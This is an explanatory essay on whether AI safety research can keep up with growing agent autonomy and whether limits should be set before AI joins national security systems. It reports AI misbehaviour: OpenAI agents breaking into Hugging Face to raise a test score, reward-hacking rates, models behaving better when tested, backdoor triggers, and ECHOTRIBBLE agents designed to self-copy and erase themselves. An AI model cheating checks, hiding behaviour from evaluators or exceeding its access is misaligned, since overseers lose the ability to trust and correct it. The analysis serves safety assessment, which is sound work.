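# Can AI safety research keep pace with autonomy, and should safeguards be decided before AI enters national security systems?

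## What is meant by autonomy, safety research and national security systems

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are handing more of their work to artificial intelligence, and people check fewer of the steps. Researchers are developing ways to make these systems behave as intended and to check whether they do, which is called safety research. People disagree about whether that research will keep pace with the systems' growing freedom to act, and about how much a government should decide before it connects one of them to a military network.

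Suppose an intelligence agency runs an AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as software and databases. Every night for a year, it has read the incoming reports and summarized them well for the analysts. A planning staff now offers it access to the command network, which carries orders and the positions of units, so it can draft orders from what it reads and pass them on. Someone has to decide whether to approve the connection and what conditions must be met first.

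AI is already entering national security systems. In May 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several other companies agreed to put their AI on highly classified networks of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), according to the Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Agencies generally still restrict such systems, and those that help with planning have no authority to execute decisions. But *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes growing pressure to loosen these restrictions, because a planning system is fully useful only when it is connected to command systems.

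### Autonomy

Autonomy means how much a system does, for how long and with what powers, without a person approving each step. It implies nothing about consciousness, and it differs from ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the freedom a system has from how reliably it uses that freedom. A poor system may have broad permissions, while a very capable one may work under close supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, which developers can vary without changing the underlying model. So a change of permissions could make the agency's summarising agent far more autonomous in an afternoon, with no new model for anyone to test.

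The amount of autonomy depends partly on how long a system works before a person steps in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company behind the Claude models timed its programming agent, Claude Code, from the moment it started work to the moment it stopped. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded, however, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. (An agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, is a measure of ability and not of these running times.)

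The rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have produced jumps, and Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust was one of the causes. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had changed how they supervised the agent rather than simply stopped supervising it. This is encouraging, but it comes from a programming tool whose user is often at the keyboard and can reverse most mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that works overnight on an unmonitored network.

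Autonomy also depends on what a system can read, what it can change, and whom it can contact. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) advises against giving an agent one overall autonomy level, since the same agent does both trivial and consequential things. It recommends sorting actions into classes, such as read-only inspection, reversible local edits, messages to outsiders, payments, and changes that are hard to reverse, and stating the permission, checkpoint, and means of recovery for each. Access alone does not give an agent authority. For example, being able to open a shared calendar does not give it the right to cancel someone else's meeting, nor does seeing a military unit's location give it the right to move that unit.

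Lastly, it matters whether anyone can undo what the system has done. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through its public interface for developers. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. These figures are only partly reassuring, because nearly half the calls were software engineering and 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. A single action can do serious damage. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), the founder of an AI company recalls a business whose agent wiped a live database. An order that a unit has already carried out is harder to undo than a bad summary, which analysts can correct the next morning.

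*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The US Army's cyber command describes a similar approach. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that his staff decide task by task what agents may do alone, and that for now a human remains in the loop on all the agents' work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). The approach assumes that a good record on one task carries over to the next, but a year of good summaries gives little evidence of how an agent will perform on other tasks.

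### Agents and autonomous weapons

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that calls one tool and a program that pursues an objective through many steps can therefore carry the same label, although they need quite different tests. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a War on the Rocks commentary by a builder of such systems, describes an agent as a model wrapped in tools, memory and planning loops. The model is often a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time.

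An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers such weapons. In a talk on AI and defence in *National Security & Defense*, Kelly (2025) gives Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's close-in weapons systems as examples of defences that need autonomy because an incoming missile leaves people too little time to decide. He notes that these systems operate in well-defined situations, so engineers can prepare for them in advance.

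A general-purpose agent in a planning staff has nearly the opposite profile. One example is Agent Network, which the Department of Defense launched in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do "not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its uses are broad and include analysing operational data, recommending courses of action and speeding up coordination between teams, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Commanders still choose, but from options the agents have prepared. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which grades agents by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for them, puts advice-only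 systems at a low level but warns that flawed advice can degrade the decisions of the people who take it. At a much higher level, people no longer supervise execution and rely on goals and constraints they set beforehand, even for irreversible actions.

Kelly borrows a test from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre argues that nobody should build a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence without a guarantee of keeping it secure. A missile interceptor has autonomy but very little generality. The summarising agent has generality and a fair amount of intelligence. Its autonomy is low mainly because it cannot reach other systems, and access to the command network would remove that limit.

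Some systems fit neither description. US Army documents for contractors describe a planned program, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for AI agents that would enter an adversary's network, find targets, copy themselves onto nearby devices and then erase themselves. The Intercept uncovered the documents, and Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises them. Operators could set in advance what and where to attack, but the agents would report back as little as possible, and "neutralizing" a target could mean permanently disabling it. These agents would be highly autonomous by every measure above, and would work like general-purpose agents while doing the job of a weapon. It is not publicly known whether a working version exists.

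### Three kinds of failure

Safety research has to deal with failures that look alike from the outside but have different causes. CNAS distinguishes unreliability, compromise by an adversary, and misalignment.

Unreliability is the familiar kind of failure, in which a system has the right goal but does not achieve it. In 1991, a software timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran.

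Compromise means that an enemy has tampered with the system. For instance, an enemy could slip doctored examples into the training data of a model that sorts drone footage, so that the model ignores any vehicle with a certain marking on its roof but otherwise works correctly.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the objectives its developers and operators intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so, and it can occur without an adversary. CNAS gives the hypothetical case of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. Greater capability would normally make an unreliable system more reliable, but it may only make this one better at finding the wrong targets. Misalignment can also stay hidden during development, because a system with the wrong objective may appear to behave correctly in tests. A model may score well without doing the task its developers meant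 (reward hacking), or detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

These categories overlap in practice. A compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools help against both. Definitions also vary. The Department of Defense's AI office defines alignment by whether models represent human preferences or values, which is broader than pursuing the operator's objectives, since a model could follow its operator's intentions exactly and still violate the values of nearly everyone else.

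Engineers can often find a fault in conventional software by inspecting it. A programmer wrote each rule, so another engineer can trace what the program will do with a given input, and can find and rewrite the code behind an error like the Patriot's. This is harder with neural networks, the kind of system beneath today's frontier models, because nobody writes their rules. A neural network consists of numbers called parameters, as many as trillions of them. It turns its input into numbers, combines these with the parameters through many layers of arithmetic, and reads the result off at the end. Training starts from parameters that produce nonsense and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the outputs score better on the training examples.

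Researchers can check the program that does the arithmetic line by line, but it would be the same whether the network had learned to spot missile launchers or school buses. What the network learned is stored in its parameters, and no single parameter stands for a rule such as "do not fire on ambulances". Researchers can study patterns among the parameters and test the network on many inputs, but they cannot yet determine from the parameters what a large network will do in a situation nobody has tried.

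Success on a hard task also does not guarantee success on an easy one. War on the Rocks cites results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours. The same model failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who had watched a human subordinate do the 30-hour task would not think to check their work on the ten-second one.

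### National security systems and critical infrastructure

"National security system" has a precise meaning in American law, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Definitions* (2020). It is an information system, telecommunications included, that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation runs on the agency's behalf. In addition, either classification procedures must protect it at all times in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, or its function, operation or use must meet one of these descriptions:

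- it involves intelligence activities;
- it involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
- it involves the command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to directly fulfilling military or intelligence missions.

Routine business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management are excluded only from the last item on the list, so a logistics program that is part of the command and control of forces still counts.

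Under this definition, the summarising agent already works inside a national security system, since its job involves intelligence activities, and the command network is also such a system. Connecting the two crosses no statutory threshold, because the statute classifies systems by function and secrecy and does not address how much a system may do unsupervised. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, most of the information-security powers of the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security do not apply to national security systems. Both systems therefore lack much of the ordinary civilian supervision, and the decision about the agent rests largely with the defence and intelligence authorities.

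Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001, in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The same law mentions telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transport. Deciding what meets the definition has proved harder, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* still lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure among the enduring concerns. Private companies run much of it, and military operations can involve it. Experts who discussed ECHOTRIBBLE with The Intercept warned that such agents could pass through a water utility's network on the way to their target.

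### The two claims

The debate is about a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that methods for controlling and checking AI systems will improve about as fast as the systems gain autonomy, and that adequate safeguards will exist by the time anyone needs them. A safeguard here is any technical, procedural or legal measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. The recommendation is that in national security systems and critical infrastructure, the people responsible should decide the acceptable risk, the safeguards and the limits of use before integration. Integration means connecting an AI system to data, networks and decisions so that the organisation's work comes to depend on it.

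One can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone may expect safety to lag and still want to field AI now because adversaries will not wait. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued along these lines on a panel with Eubank, warning against holding back from the technology "because of potential fears". Someone else may be optimistic about safety research as a whole and still want the limits in writing first, because progress in the field does not establish that a particular agent is fit for a particular network. According to CNAS, developers' remedies for misaligned behaviour had sometimes kept pace with more capable models and sometimes lagged up to early 2026.

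## How to tell whether safety research is keeping pace

Whether remedies have kept pace with models depends on what "keeping pace" means. Some people mean that the output of safety research (its methods, findings and trained people) grows as fast as the models' abilities. Others mean that serious failures become rarer as fast as agents take on more work, so the total harm does not rise. For an official who must approve or refuse a connection, it means that the evidence is ready when the decision is due. Engineers call such evidence, and the confidence it justifies, assurance.

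Research output, agents' failure rates and the readiness of assurance for a particular use can change independently. Safety researchers could double their output in a year without producing anything the planning staff could use, if none of the work concerned agents that draft orders. Most agents write software, where developers notice mistakes and fix them, so the overall failure rate could fall while nobody knew the rate on a command network. Assurance could also be ready in a year when the field made little progress, if the agent's connection to the network were limited enough. An agent that can read unit positions but cannot send anything needs far less testing than one that can pass on orders.

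For integration, timely assurance matters most, because the official must decide about one system, on one network, on a particular date, and the staff will soon depend on the result. Assurance is evidence that failures in that setting will be rare enough, so the failure rate still matters. Research output matters only as far as it helps to produce that evidence. A department can always have its assurance ready by asking for very little, unless someone has fixed the standard beforehand. But timely assurance is a practical definition of keeping pace, because whoever sets the schedule has some control over whether the assurance arrives in time. The official can't order researchers to solve alignment by March, but can postpone the connection from March to September.

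### How METR measures a time horizon

Measuring how quickly agents are becoming able to do longer work helps show how much assurance has to improve. Most tests measure this poorly because models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoids this problem by putting tasks from several tests on one scale, the time a human expert needs. The easiest tasks take a software developer a second or so, and the hardest take more than a working day.

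METR has skilled people attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often they succeed. For each model it fits a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%. If b were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

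In January 2026 METR revised its estimates, enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The 50% horizon of the best models has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval: 107 to 161 days), and every 88.6 days since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the horizons behind this trend: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

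The 12-hour figure is very rough, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot, and there were few that Opus 4.6 could not do. A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR's revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

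Errors in human completion times affect METR's time horizon trend less than they affect the individual horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. METR's revision shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones.

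Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

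METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models' abilities were still growing exponentially on tasks where a computer can check success, but they did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the results useful. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety research, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will speed up safety work as much as it speeds up programming.

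A more basic objection is that horizons measured on tidy tasks exaggerate what agents can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. In the company data, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raises the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap exists because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work.

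If Naam is right, agents are less capable than the chart suggests, but this does not make them safer to connect. A planning staff that used the chart to set an agent's permissions would give the agent more freedom than its reliability justified.

### How longer tasks add to the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent averages one serious error per 1,000 hours of work, and that errors are equally likely at any moment. The chance of at least one error in a task of t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/1000). This is 0.1% for a one-hour task and about 15% for a 160-hour task, which is about four working weeks. The error rate is the same in both tasks, but the longer one gives the agent more time to make an error.

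To keep the risk per task constant, the error rate has to fall by the same factor as task length grows. If task length doubles every 130.8 days, it grows by 2^(365/130.8) in a year, which is about 6.9. So the error rate must fall about sevenfold a year. The result depends heavily on which of METR's trends one uses:

| Trend | Doubling time | Yearly fall in the error rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
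| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

A large improvement can therefore still be too small. If developers halve the error rate in a year, to one per 2,000 hours, while tasks grow from four weeks to about 1,100 hours, the chance of a serious error per task rises from 15% to over 40%. If an organisation also gives its agents more tasks each year, the expected number of serious errors rises further.

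The same arithmetic shows how low a standard a 50% horizon is. An agent that failed at a constant rate and had a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. (Failing at a task is usually much less serious than wiping a database, so METR's failure rates cannot stand in for the rate of serious errors.)

The constant-rate model is inaccurate in several ways, some of which make it too pessimistic. A long task gives an agent time to notice its own mistakes, and a person can check the work halfway through. The *Planned Obsolescence* post also argues that month-long projects usually divide into smaller pieces, which different agents could do separately. If people inspected each piece before using it, a 160-hour project might be closer to 20 one-day tasks, with 20 chances to catch an error. But an early mistake that nobody catches can ruin all the work that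 depends on it.

Task length is also a poor guide to danger. Claude Mythos Preview failed a ten-second task after succeeding at a 30-hour one, which would be extremely unlikely if errors simply accumulated with time. Some tasks, even short ones, contain a step that the agent gets wrong. The calculation also leaves out the agent's permissions and whether anyone can undo its actions.

The model works worst for compromise and misalignment. An agent with a hidden trigger might work perfectly for 10,000 hours and then fail at the moment an enemy chooses. The average error rate over those hours would be almost no help in predicting the failure. Every copy of the agent could also fail at once, so adding more copies as a check would not help much. The sevenfold figure is therefore best treated as a rough target for ordinary unreliability, not as a guide to compromise or misalignment.

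It also describes what agents could do rather than what people let them do. In programming, the tasks people hand over do seem to be getting longer at a similar rate, since the longest runs of Anthropic's Claude Code nearly doubled in length in about three months. A defence ministry could instead hold task length fixed for a year, and then any fall in the error rate would reduce the risk per task.

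### Faster development at Anthropic

The trend may be speeding up because AI companies use their models to build the next ones. METR examined this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, computing data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

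Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and it attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the company's use of AI. Naam cites a different analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. AI use would then account for less of it, although spending covers a good deal besides training compute.

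The doubling is far from certain. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats. The estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, but further automation of research could make it too low. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

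METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some independent support for the claim about well-specified work. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and its result was a number anyone could check, so it doesn't show whether the speed-up extends to work that depends heavily on judgement.

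Outsiders cannot fully check METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the company had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but a government that wants to rely on the estimate must either trust METR's judgement or ask to see the full report. Even the full report might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

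The main consequence for assurance is less time. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez points out that if each model helps to build its successor sooner, each generation leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. On the trend since 2023, models' time horizons grow by about half in that period, so even a prompt assessment is partly out of date by the time it is finished.

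Safety assurance has already arrived late or fallen short in some cases. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR was criticising the report's argument and did not show that the risk was high. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* recounts that in November METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration of AI development then under way. Sources shared by governments also fall behind. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in October 2025 that they were publishing an early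 update to the International AI Safety Report because a yearly edition could not keep up.

### Why safety has no single measure

Nobody has a sound way to plot safety alongside autonomy on METR's chart to see whether the gap is widening. A time horizon works because METR can see whether an agent completed a task, and because the time a human would need gives very different tasks a common unit. Safety is largely the absence of certain events, some of which are too rare to appear in any practical number of trials. There is also no obvious common unit for failures as different as leaking a document, following a hidden instruction and pursuing the wrong target.

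Models can also distort the measurement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its plans to assess whether AI systems would take catastrophic actions in practice, rather than whether they could. Evaluation awareness makes this difficult, since systems typically notice when they are being tested and behave better. Capability tests have a milder version of this problem. A model may deliberately underperform, but if it completes a 12-hour task, it is clearly able to do so. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently outside it.

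A safeguard's score also depends on what it is guarding against. METR had one model watch another and flag when it was secretly pursuing an extra task, and the detection rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. So a monitor that catches nearly every attempt this year could catch fewer next year because the agent has improved, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Researchers do measure improvements in particular safeguards, but each result is specific to the safeguard and threat tested. The setting matters too. The summarising agent would need a new safety estimate as soon as it gained access to the command network, even though its time horizon would not have changed.

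Without a direct measure, people often count safety researchers, funding or papers. These counts can show whether the field is growing and whether it is small compared with the effort to make models more capable. They can also reveal neglected areas. If no safety researchers were working on agents for classified networks, for example, it would be safe to conclude that no assurance for those agents was coming.

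Counts of safety researchers and papers are much less useful for showing that safety is keeping pace. It is hard to decide whom to count, because an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully is improving both the product and, arguably, its alignment. Even a perfect count would not measure progress. If the number of safety papers doubled in a year while time horizons grew sevenfold, safety would not necessarily have fallen behind, because one paper might remove a whole class of failures while a hundred others remove none. Headcounts are also becoming harder to interpret as AI does more of each researcher's work.

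METR's work at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. That is a tiny team for an inquiry into a leading AI company, yet it produced some of the best outside evidence about how fast a frontier developer is moving, because Anthropic let it see data that almost no one else had seen. Ten times as many researchers could not have done the same work without that access, and a larger METR team would have faced the same redactions.

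## Why many expect safety to mature alongside autonomy

Many people expect safety to keep up with autonomy, although nobody can chart its progress. They give four main reasons: customers will pay for systems they can trust, safeguards are already getting better, AI can do much of the safety research, and developers can slow down if safety falls behind. People who rely on the last reason accept that safety may not keep up without a slowdown.

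### Customers want systems they can trust

Developers have a commercial reason to prevent failures such as an agent deleting a customer's files, because these failures make the product worse. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 experts from 13 countries contributed, describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting agents. A developer that removed those worries could expect to sell more.

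In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the pressure also works through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He gives no figures, and his company benefits if people believe him. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, which would mislead its rivals.

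The main objection is that customers can see capability much more easily than alignment. A planning staff can find out in a week whether an agent writes good summaries, but not whether it would pursue the wrong objective in a crisis. When OpenAI released its Astra model, it called it the most intelligent and most aligned model available. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks what OpenAI means by "aligned" and why it thinks Astra is more aligned than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Another post there, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that OpenAI probably trained Astra much as it had trained Sol, a misaligned model it had released less than two months earlier. This evidence is circumstantial, but customers have little better evidence available.

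Customers also have no strong reason to pay for the safety of other people. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents ran on an internal model, so no customer could have prevented the attack by refusing to buy the model.

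The Singapore Consensus also contains some evidence against the market argument. Revenues from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year, so safety worries can't have put off that many buyers. It also argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If the market already paid well for safety, developers would presumably have been using the existing methods.

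Better information could help the market work. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that compares frontier models on 17 safety tests. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, but it pays for the public ones itself and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

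A defence ministry has more power than most customers because it can refuse to buy a system until the developer supplies the evidence it wants. But developers will supply what the ministry asks for, so someone must first work out what evidence to request. The market argument is therefore reasonable for failures that customers notice and can trace to the product, such as a wiped database, but much weaker for hidden misalignment.

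### Safeguards have improved, but unevenly

The best evidence of progress comes from people who try to break safeguards. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, in the later one.

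This is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, which is among the most heavily defended. It doesn't mean that safeguards in general get 40 times better every six months. The expert broke the earlier model with a method that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. Progress was much slower for other kinds of misuse and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

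Seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert. It may be enough to discourage an amateur, who would need far longer, but an intelligence service that wanted to subvert an agent on a command network could assign a team to it for a year.

The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that models become harder to fool simply by becoming more capable. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The amount of effort developers put into defences seemed to matter most. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a code or language that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

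FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also shows the effect of effort. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four frontier models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

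FAR.AI concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", since every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence. This is encouraging about what developers can achieve, but less so for the forecast that safety will keep pace, because two of the four developers had evidently not made that choice, and $14,000 is a trivial sum for a government.

Jailbreaks involve a user who wants the model to misbehave. Reward hacking is closer to what worries a planning staff, because the agent cheats without anyone asking it to. Gray Swan put models in 25 scenarios where they could pass a check without doing the task. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives these results:

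| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's own announcement gives the lowest rate as 0.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't Google's newest model, so the gap between developers' best models may be smaller than the table suggests. Still, the leading models show that low rates are possible, though developers have also released capable models without achieving them.

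Even the low rates may be too high for an agent that works alone. Suppose the summarising agent gets 100 chances to cheat in a month and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^100. With p at 0.8% this is about 55%, and with p at 4.1% it is over 98%. To get the monthly chance down to 1%, p would have to be about 0.01%, or one-eightieth of Astra's rate. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan making a similar point and saying developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%".

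The rates also depend heavily on the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of METR tasks. Opus 4.6 is older than the models in the table, so some of the difference may be real progress. But nobody can tell how much without running the older and newer models on both tests, and neither test resembles a command network.

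Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, are more relevant to an agent that reads intelligence reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. So a developer can have one of the best models on one test and one of the worst on another. An adversary who could plant documents in what the agent reads each night would get far more than 15 attempts.

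In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues wrote in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* that it was unclear whether gains in capability had brought similar gains in safety, partly because most evaluations covered only one type of input or threat. The later results show that some safeguards have improved a great deal, but they don't justify assuming that any particular model has those safeguards.

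### AI can do some of the safety research

If AI speeds up the work of making models more capable, it might speed up safety research as well. Human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow", according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, whereas a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. If AI did this research, safety work would go faster as models improved faster.

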